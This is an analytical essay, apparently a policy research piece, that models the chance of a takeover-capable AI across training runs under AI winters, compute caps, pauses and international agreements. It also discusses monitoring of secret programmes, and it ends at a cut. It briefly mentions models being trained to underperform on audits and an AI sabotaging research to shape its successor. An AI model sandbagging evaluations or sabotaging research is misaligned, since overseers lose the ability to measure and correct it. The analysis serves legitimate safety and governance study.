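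So the number of training runs before a takeover-capable system becomes likely depends on how far each run advances frontier capabilities.

The third row matches a calculation in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* that better algorithms and hardware would still add an order of magnitude of effective compute every 1.6 years if investment grew only as fast as the economy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was less hopeful in an earlier study, which concluded that such gains were unlikely to fully offset slower growth in compute. In the running example, they offset about half of it.

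Both views treat algorithms and compute as separate, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe algorithmic progress with a standard equation from the economics of research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms and $E$ is the compute spent on experiments. A higher $\beta$ means that further improvements are harder to find, and a higher $\lambda$ means that extra experiments help more. If $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$, so halving the growth rate of $E$ eventually halves the growth rate of $A$. In the last row of the table, compute growth drops from fivefold to 1.4-fold, about a fifth of the former rate on a logarithmic scale, so algorithms improve only 1.26-fold a year.

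The same equation shows what happens if compute stops growing altogether. Algorithmic progress slows down but never quite ends. After $t$ years, the total gain is

$$g\,\tau \ln\left(1 + \frac{t}{\tau}\right)$$

where $g$ is the starting rate and $\tau$ is how long that rate takes to halve. A reply to *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that the rate would halve two or three years after companies stopped adding compute and staff, partly because they would learn to use what they had more effectively. With $\tau$ at two and a half years, the 24% in the table becomes 18%, and an even chance takes about 217 runs, or eleven years. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithms to adjust faster than that, which would lower the chance further.

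Their evidence for the link between compute and capability is reasonable but thin. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. But because the algorithms stay the same within each family, the comparison cannot test the most important assumption here, that algorithmic progress depends on compute. They also assume that compute, never the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. That rules out automated researchers speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), there is a good chance that a lack of compute would not prevent such a speed-up, in which case even the 24% could be too low.

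### Whether a slowdown is coming

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a report by Epoch AI, examined power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays within a training run. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's, which would cover 2.6 of the four orders of magnitude in the running example even without better algorithms.

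Power and chips are the tightest of these limits. Chip output depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, both in short supply, and a training run in 2030 could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts from a local power supply, as The Decoder reported. The leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if past trends held, according to an Epoch AI estimate in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Developers would probably have to spread a run that size over several sites.

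Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also expects growth to continue until the end of the decade, and lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. This is compatible with Epoch AI's warning about lead times, since companies may be unable or unwilling to finance everything that is technically possible. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in scale since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that it stops making economic sense to train for more than about nine months. The length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year and should reach that limit around 2027.

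Toby Ord expects a slowdown because companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Reinforcement learning started from a very small share of training compute, which left room for fast growth. He thought companies could multiply it by about ten before it matched pretraining, and by about ten again before growth had to slow. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, which suggests that much of this room is gone. Ord also thinks scaling gives poor returns. He told 80,000 Hours that each halving of one measure of error takes a million times as much compute.

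Measured trends do not show a slowdown yet. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Supply is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year for newly sold chips, and customer demand appears to be outpacing it.

The leading laboratories can for a while increase their compute faster than the world's total grows, because they started with a small share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew fourfold a year and the world's total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years. Other companies need chips too, so the three could not reach that point, and their compute growth would probably have to slow by 2028.

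Slower growth in compute might not be obvious straight away, because developers take time to learn how to use much larger clusters. One guess, in the reply to *Slowdown After 2028*, is that if compute growth drops sharply by 2029, AI progress won't look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

### Why the yearly chance may peak and then fall

80,000 Hours argues that money, chips and researchers cannot keep multiplying at their current rates much beyond 2030. It therefore expects that if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, the chance of its arrival in any later year will be substantially lower. This contradicts what people often assume when they don't know when advanced AI will arrive, which is that every year is about equally likely.

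The reasoning matches the requirement model, in which risk is highest when effective compute grows fastest. Suppose the running example continues at full speed for two years, after which budgets level off and algorithmic progress slows in proportion. The chance of crossing the threshold is 29% in the first year and, if it isn't crossed then, 42% in the second. In the third year the chance drops to 15%, compared with 71% at full speed, even though laboratories still complete twenty runs.

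Assuming no major pause, the 80,000 Hours article very roughly puts 40% on AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. Its author says these figures can shift by 25 points from one day to the next, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

Davidson's older and much lower estimates show a similar pattern. His 8% chance of AGI by 2036 works out at about 0.5% a year, while his 20% chance by 2100 implies only about 0.2% a year after 2036. The yearly chance falls partly because he assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% afterwards, and that spending on the largest run levels off at \$1 billion. His method also lowers the estimate with every failed trial.

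Anyone who thinks ideas are the main obstacle can expect the yearly chance of AGI to rise later instead of peaking early. *Views on when AGI comes* gives a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and 40–45% in the 45 years after that, because AI seems to lack some necessary ideas and nobody knows how many. At the middle of those ranges, the yearly chance rises from about 0.5% to 1.4%. These are rough guesses too, but they show that the early peak depends on compute being the main thing missing. If ideas matter more, a winter that drove researchers out of the field could lower the yearly chance much more than one caused by expensive chips, which might have little effect.

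### What a plateau reveals about the current method

A plateau changes the risk and is also evidence, but what we can infer from it depends on its cause. If progress stops because nobody can afford a larger run, we learn almost nothing about what a larger run would do. If several companies train much larger models and get little in return, the current method is probably near its limit.

Suppose there is an even chance that more scale would still help. A large run might disappoint anyway because of bad data or an engineering mistake, say with a chance of one in twenty. If the method is near its limit, the chance of a disappointing result is one in two. After one such result, the chance that scale would still help falls from 50% to

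$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

A second disappointing run would lower it to 1% if the two runs were independent. They rarely would be, because companies use similar data and training methods, so the same mistake could spoil both.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how such a plateau might end. Progress slows in 2026 as data and investment run short. The leading company then gambles on a last run that uses a new training approach and five times the compute of any public model. Either the model is only slightly better and an AI winter follows, or the run succeeds and the race resumes.

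In the running example, a fivefold increase in compute has a 17% chance of crossing the threshold, compared with about 1% for forty repeated runs in a complete stall. If earlier failures leave only a 9% chance that scale helps, the last run's chance of crossing falls to about 1.6%. That figure ignores the new training approach, which could be more dangerous than the added compute.

Plateaus in AI have been easy to misjudge. In 2024 many people thought progress had stalled because larger pretraining runs were giving smaller gains, just as reasoning models were starting to work. The next year, *Slowdown After 2028* raised the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. It cited an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the pretrained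 models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts.

This apparent ceiling has not stopped progress so far. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article's author predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had already saturated the benchmark by September 2026. High scores don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, but they show that it is risky to infer a lasting limit from a method's early results.

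A new method could also end a real plateau. 80,000 Hours counts a new driver of progress every year or two and a more fundamental advance about once a decade. The second rate happens to match the 10% yearly chance assumed earlier for finding a missing method. 80,000 Hours expects this to continue as long as compute and research talent keep growing, so the rate should be lower in a winter, but not zero, because cheaper computing lets researchers test old ideas that were once too expensive to try. Chips and methods that build up unused during the winter (an overhang) could also make the first large run afterward a bigger step.

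### The same capability in more hands

While the leading developers are stalled, a given capability keeps getting cheaper to train. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, a training run that costs \$1 billion today would cost about \$13 million in three years. 80,000 Hours gives the example of GPT-4, whose final training run probably cost about \$40 million. About two years later, DeepSeek reported spending \$6 million on the final run for V3, a significantly better model.

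While progress continues at full speed, cheaper training adds little to the chance of crossing the threshold, because the developers who benefit are still well behind. They can catch up if progress at the frontier stalls. A company seven months behind would get there after seven months at its former pace, and its runs would then count as frontier runs. With five times as many developers at the frontier, there would be 200 frontier runs in two years instead of 40. But if the scatter between runs is 0.1 orders of magnitude, the extra runs raise the chance of crossing the threshold only from 1.1% to 2.3%. With a scatter of 0.34, which may be more realistic for companies with different recipes, the chance rises from 3.8% to about 8%.

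The spread has a larger effect on what people do with systems that already exist. In the second ending of the Centre for Future Generations scenario, a rival builds a model that matches the leader's within four months and publishes it with safeguards against misuse. A group of researchers removes the safeguards, and automated attacks spread through businesses and local governments. Although the story is invented, nobody could recall a real model either once copies were on the internet. Preventing harm would then depend on every user being careful, rather than on one careful company.

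Wider access could also prolong the slowdown. 80,000 Hours expects that if AI stops improving, free models will catch up with paid ones and cut into the leaders' profits, which would make the next large run harder to finance. But more groups could then afford to test unusual ideas at what used to be frontier scale. Suppose, as before, that there is a 50% chance that a takeover-capable system needs a new method. If wider access doubled the yearly chance of finding it from 10% to 20%, the risk over two years of a stall would rise from 10% to about 19%, even if no company trained a larger model.

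## When governments or companies slow progress on purpose

In a deliberate slowdown, unlike in an AI winter, developers still have money, chips and researchers, but a rule or a promise keeps them from putting everything into more capable models. The number of training runs before a takeover-capable system therefore depends on how the restriction affects training runs while it lasts and where the spare chips and ideas go.

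In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP complains that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies. Those policies would affect the number of training runs, their size and the capability gained from each very differently.

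### Four rules and their effect on training runs

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and a lag on the models that companies use for AI research. The table compares these measures with a cap on training compute.

| Rule | Number of frontier runs | Size of the largest run | What carries on improving |
|---|---|---|---|
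| Pause | None | None | Chip stocks, untested ideas, the efficiency of existing models |
| Cap on training compute | No limit below the cap | Fixed | Algorithms |
| Minimum shares | Fewer, or as many smaller ones | No fixed limit | Chips, and algorithms more slowly |
| Nine-month lag | No limit | No limit | Everything, with less help from AI |

A government could enforce a pause by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies might still stockpile data for later training runs. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

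The proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would also have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since otherwise they could get around the 5% limit by having a customer do capability work for them.

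A cap on the share of compute used for research doesn't limit the size of each run. Suppose a company used to spend half its compute on research and can now spend only 5%. It could do as many runs as before at a tenth of the size, or a tenth as many at the old size. In the running example, where effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the smaller runs would reach the old frontier in about ten months. With these smaller runs, the chance of crossing the threshold within two years would fall from 59% to 34%, or further if algorithmic progress also slowed. But if the company did two full-size runs a year instead of twenty, the chance could stay close to 59%. The main constraint would then be that the company had almost no compute left for experiments.

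The AI Futures Project also modelled how its rules would affect takeoff, the period between the Automated Coder and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. It found that a constant share adds time mostly at fairly low capability levels. The project considers this the wrong place to add it, because the last stretch of takeoff is the most dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why with a simpler model. At full speed, a laboratory puts half its compute into capability research, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. Putting a 5% share into Gan's equations stretches takeoff to about 33 months, or 28 if the safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes. So a 90% cut in research compute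 less than doubles the time. About 14 of the 15 extra months come in the first half of the climb in capability, because by the second half the laboratory has far more chips and much better AI researchers.

Under the nine-month lag, companies could use an AI model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Unlike the share rule, the lag would slow research more as AI becomes more capable. If the coding speed-up grows as Kokotajlo estimates, the lag would cut today's speed-up from 2× to about 1.3×, and a later speed-up of 20× to about 6.5×. The AI Futures Project also finds that the lag allows faster progress than the share rule at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

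A lag before companies use new models for AI research has some odd political advantages. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the lag because they think it would change little. Companies would probably also release models to the public before using them in their own laboratories, so outsiders would see new abilities first. The lag also delays when an AI could sabotage research and shape its successor to serve its own goals. But auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research, which seems harder than counting chips.

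The group is confident that aggressive pacing makes sense once companies have roughly reached the Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting today would clearly help, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good.

Companies could also slow down without a law. IFP lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the leaders who have said they would support managing the pace. But a company that stops alone removes only its own runs. In the requirement model, the total chance hardly changes if others keep moving the frontier at the same speed. An agreement between all the leading companies would do much more, but the AI Futures Project calls such agreements very fragile because any one company could restart the race by leaving.

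### A halt, and why it can't rely on a cap alone

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt AI progress, potentially for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no permission.

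The ban would cover every frontier run and many well behind the frontier. Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute limit, and even DeepSeek's R1 used four times the limit. To enforce the ban, the coalition would trace existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect every sizeable cluster. The largest group of chips allowed outside a monitored site would be equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about \$500,000 in 2025.

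A cap fixes the size of runs but not what developers get out of them. Suppose that a government holds runs to a hundredth of the compute of today's frontier. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the capped runs regain today's capability after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

At sixfold a year it takes 2.6 years. In the running example, with twenty runs a year and threefold algorithmic progress, the first 84 runs under this cap would add almost nothing to the risk. After that, the risk would rise by about 12 percentage points a year and reach 50% after 8.4 years and 168 runs, compared with 34 runs at full speed. That is a long delay for a single rule, but people could easily mistake the quiet early years for proof that the cap works permanently.

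Falling compute requirements also make a cap harder to enforce. If they fall threefold a year, a job that takes 1,600 H100s today would take 16 in 4.2 years, which is under the limit for unmonitored chips. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

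Progress is uneven. One estimate is that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Two discoveries of that size would use up most of a hundredfold margin, possibly with little warning.

Whether algorithms would improve threefold a year under a cap depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. A cap on the size of each run doesn't reduce total compute, so a company could use the chips it had set aside for one giant run to do thousands of small experiments. If total compute is frozen or cut as well, the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use predicts much slower progress. The table is based on the earlier assumptions (threefold improvement a year at first, halving after two and a half years if compute is fixed) and on the further assumption that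 research speed rises with the square root of compute. These assumptions are guesses, and the last row is very sensitive to them.

| Compute for experiments | Time until runs capped at a hundredth regain today's capability |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing, so algorithms improve 3x a year | 4.2 years |
| Stays at today's level | 11 years |
| Falls to a hundredth of today's level | About 110 years |

Some techniques may also help only in very large runs, so developers under a cap might gain little from them. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan, one commenter claims, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale in this way. Another expects that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips would by themselves provide 15 to 30 extra years in many scenarios, even if research continued. That is plausible if the limits apply to all compute,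 but much less so if they apply only to the largest runs.

Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on this, so their agreement also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm in a medium-sized run would be a sign of forbidden work elsewhere.

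In the running example, such an agreement would reduce the risk from declared runs to nearly zero while it lasted. The remaining risk would come from hidden projects, countries that refuse to join, and approaches to AI that need far less compute than deep learning.

### AI 2040 and the chips that pile up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach to compute. The group presents this detailed scenario for a policy called Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

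Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, describes the stages. The two countries take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and spend several years using them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

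Plan A therefore doesn't stop training runs for long. It limits the gain from each run and favors gains from more chips over gains from better algorithms, partly because a very large model that reasons in readable text is probably easier to supervise than a smaller one whose reasoning nobody can read.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines the overhang of chips and methods that accumulates during a slowdown because companies can't fully use them. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress in which AI improves AI) about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without Plan A would take about two weeks if the plan broke down in 2033, and less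 than a day if it broke down in 2040.

Unused methods also accumulate. Under the deal, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and the participating countries decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. *AI 2040* describes a breakthrough that would let AIs keep learning on the job. The breakthrough becomes public almost immediately, and *AI 2040* acknowledges that it would help any covert project enormously. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to use such a breakthrough.

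In the running example, suppose a pause lasts two years while chips and algorithms keep improving at their old rates. Nobody crosses the threshold during the pause, but if the first run afterwards uses all the accumulated chips and algorithmic improvements, it covers 2.35 orders of magnitude and has a 59% chance of crossing. Without the pause, that 59% chance would have been spread over forty runs, and developers could have examined thirty-nine models along the way. The first run after the pause has a 35% chance of crossing if only chips accumulate, and 24% if only algorithms improve.

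There are good reasons to expect a smaller jump. Nobody would have tested the new methods at full scale, so the first attempt to combine them might well fail. Researchers would also find fewer new methods without compute for experiments. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, which Gan's model leaves out, although sales to customers would probably keep demand for chips high. And a government that controls the restart can let capability rise in small steps, as the moving ceiling in Plan A does. The overhang is most dangerous if the pause ends because the agreement collapses, since nobody would then control the restart.

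The AI Futures Project considers overhang a smaller problem for a purely American slowdown because it expects one to last at most about a year. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for an international slowdown. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put nearly all of its own in Canada, within American reach. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If one country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's computers.

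Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from striking, but this scheme requires a strike. Suppose the United States cheats and China has to respond. If China destroys the American data centres, it loses its own, and American compute would go from about twice China's to about ten times. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. If China hesitated for a few days, it might be too late.

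Forethought leans towards first banning new chip factories and data centres while letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. Less unused capacity for rapid progress, or overhang, would build up, so the pause would be more stable. If the resulting systems proved hard to supervise, countries could still switch to adding chips, whereas people who had built enormously valuable data centres would be very reluctant to demolish them. However, algorithms leak more easily than hardware, so covert projects would benefit from each advance. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, and grants that overhang is a minor concern for anyone who already considers catastrophe nearly certain without a deal.

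### Undeclared runs and the time left to respond

Any count of training runs under an agreement leaves out undeclared runs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is reassuring for a ten-year deal, and it is one reason Plan A doesn't aim for a fifty-year deal.

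Gan arrives at a much shorter deadline, which is how long the leader has to notice and respond before it is overtaken if two countries have stopped and the follower secretly starts again. With a six-month lead, the leader has 12 months at the start of the pause. This is twice the original lead because the follower makes most of its progress by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer.

The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks during a pause, even if both sides comply fully, because installed compute keeps growing. A programme that starts later begins with more chips and closes the same gap sooner. After two years of full compliance, catching up takes only 5.74 months.

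Gan then works out when honest behaviour pays. Let $m$ be the rate at which monitoring finds a secret programme, per month, and $w$ the time before the follower overtakes. The chance of getting caught in time is $1 - e^{-mw}$. In the worked example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an unanswered secret advance at 3.2. A country that gets caught ends up in the race. It therefore stays honest only if

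$$2.5 \ge (1 - e^{-mw}) \times 1.0 + e^{-mw} \times 3.2$$

which works out as $m \ge 0.383/w$. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring the deal needs. But monitoring costs each country $27m$, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most 0.056. The two limits meet when the catch-up time is 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Will both countries pay? |
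|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, but the pause in AI 2040 is supposed to last five years. The agreement holds until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if monitoring costs twice as much. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement fails in month 10.9, which is a fairly strong argument for limiting chips as well as training. Countries that are closer rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

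At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence would catch only 32% of secret programmes in time. This would deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Anyone whose main aim is to prevent undeclared runs would need much more monitoring than the table shows.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also counts being overtaken as a serious defeat. In the main example, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of takeoff first. If only finishing first matters, which is closer to what the decade-long estimate assumes, the secret programme achieves little. Still, it seems right that inspectors could report for two years that neither country's models had improved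 while the deal became easier to break.

Some people want to stop researchers from publishing algorithmic advances, since open publication gave every laboratory the transformer. But a commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion points out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research and someone found a very efficient method, both governments would know it. Either could then run it on a few hidden chips without the other noticing.

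### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to a purely American slowdown is that China would win. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. It argues that the United States could use most of that year and speed up again if China came close. Slowing down while companies improve their security could even lengthen the lead, because China might obtain the results if they raced ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would have only around six months, and conclude that only a global agreement would be enough.

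When a rival ignores a slowdown rule, the rule's design can determine whether it lowers or raises the risk of a global catastrophe. In Gan's simulations with a rival racing at full speed, a rule that leaves 5% of compute for capability research and puts 25% into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 41%. A lag on research models raises it from 80% to 87%. The lag slows the leader late in takeoff, which is an advantage in a single country but here lets the less careful rival catch up when both have very capable systems. Both results assume that the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff. If the danger from the rival continues afterwards, the probability is 99% without any rule, 97% with the lag and 86% with the compute shares.

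Slowing AI also has drawbacks, and its supporters mostly admit them. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would forgo useful abilities, give up the American lead and hurt financial markets. They consider this worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is only 10%, an argument that is strong only for people who accept that figure. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and Plan A assumes spectacular growth from the AIs it permits. IFP would limit the drawbacks by making the slowdown conditional. The government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have to move resources to other work, such as safety research or new applications. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

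That depends on governments being able to tell when a company has crossed a threshold, and IFP itself says that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast any of this. Experts' measurements also conflict. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Training compute is easier to measure, but a fixed amount of it yields more capability every year, as the cap shows.

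The usual approach is to combine several rough measurements. The AI Futures Project would let auditors check compute shares, which are hard to fake, and adjust them according to capability tests, some of them private so that companies can't train for them. A company might train its models to underperform, but auditors could train the models further on the relevant tasks to reveal what they can do, and check the company's records for signs that it had done this. Scher and colleagues set their limit far below the frontier because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They would also rather stop early than wait for better measurements, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one.

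## Whether slower progress lowers the risk or prolongs it

During a halt on training, people keep using existing models, and every month of use is another chance for one of them to do something disastrous. A slowdown could therefore reduce the danger from new models while prolonging exposure to old ones. Which effect is larger depends mainly on what people learn in the extra time and how dangerous the existing models are.

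### Danger from advancing and danger from waiting

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models both effects, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each gain in capability. State hazard is the danger of having models of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month.

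A training run adds step hazard only if it moves the frontier forward, so a run that repeats the last one adds none. State hazard doesn't depend on training. Both hazards measure the risk of the catastrophe itself, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control, so they cover the whole chain from yield to a successful takeover, unlike the per-run chances in earlier sections.

Suppose that forty runs over two years take the frontier from one level of capability to another. Each run adds 0.01 of step hazard, and the models in use add 0.005 of state hazard a month. The cumulative hazard is 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52, which gives a 41% chance of catastrophe. At half speed, the same progress takes four years and eighty runs. Each run advances half as far and adds half as much step hazard, so the total step hazard is still 0.40. The state hazard doubles to 0.24 because the period is twice as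 long, and this raises the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

### What people learn in the extra time

The example leaves out safety research, which is the usual reason for wanting more time. Gan includes it by writing the hazard rate as

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

$F$ is frontier capability, which runs from 0 at the start of takeoff (the Automated Coder) to 1 at the end, and $\dot F$ is how fast it rises. The state hazard is $h(F)$ per month. The step hazard is $k(F)$ per unit of capability, or $k(F)\dot F$ per month. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning models, testing them and understanding what happens inside them. Each increase of 0.69 in $S$ halves both hazards, for the current model and every later one.

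If nobody learns anything, $S$ stays at zero. In a short time $dt$ the frontier advances by $dF = \dot F\,dt$, so the cumulative hazard over the whole climb is

$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{\dot F}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

Speed appears only in the first term, so if progress is slower at every level of capability, state hazard rises, step hazard stays the same, and total risk goes up. Gan credits this accounting to *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2026 working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, which separates risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress.

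Learning can reverse the result. Suppose that a laboratory pauses for a short time and afterwards carries on exactly as it would have done. The cumulative hazard it saves per month of pause is

$$v = mA - w$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in a month, $A$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead and $w$ is the monthly hazard of standing still. The first term is what the new knowledge will prevent, and the second is the price of waiting for it. A pause lowers the risk only if $v$ is positive.

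So learning is not always enough to make delay safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, describes a world in which every model is equally dangerous to use and advancing adds no further danger. Delay always increases the risk there, even though researchers learn every month, because the later models they learn to protect are no more dangerous than the one already in use. The case for delay therefore depends on later models being considerably more dangerous than current ones.

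### Eighteen months with most of the danger at the end

Gan builds a numerical example on judgments by the AI Futures Project. In the group's own worked example, an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Both percentages are illustrative rather than measured.

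Half of a growing stock of compute goes to capability research, as in Gan's model of a pause between two countries, and another 5% goes to safety research. By the end of takeoff, AI makes research ten times as fast as it was at the start. State and step hazard contribute equally, and three-quarters of the hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range.

Because research keeps accelerating, the frontier takes 15 months to get halfway. Three-quarters of the risk then falls in the last three months. The hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. If it stayed at 1.2 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%.

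At twenty runs a year, this takeoff would contain thirty runs. If the hazard is spread evenly over the runs in each period, each of the first twenty-five carries a risk of about 1.4%, and each of the last five about 19%. These figures include the danger of using the models as well as of training them. After twenty-five safe runs, a laboratory would still face three-quarters of the cumulative hazard.

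The example also needs a figure for how much safety research achieves. Gan gets it by treating the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which the laboratory keeps up its usual safety research. That is a strong assumption, because the AI Futures Project's figure was for a different policy. It implies that each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year, 36% of the later hazard is left:

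$$1.386 \times 0.356 + 0.018 = 0.511$$

The state hazard during the pause itself is 0.018. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a 75% chance, and one of 0.511 gives a 40% chance. The 40% is therefore an input to the model and provides no evidence that a pause would work.

If the laboratory uses the pause to move its capability-research compute to safety, it has eleven times as much compute for safety research. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so learning speeds up only 2.16-fold. Even so, the model predicts that only 11% of the later hazard remains and that the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%.

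The 15% also depends on what happens when the pause ends. The laboratory has four times as much compute by then, but it resumes its original schedule a year late and gives the spare compute to customers. Gan also tries a pause that starts six weeks into takeoff, after which the laboratory again spends half of its now much larger compute on capability research. The chance is then 20%.

### When a pause comes too late

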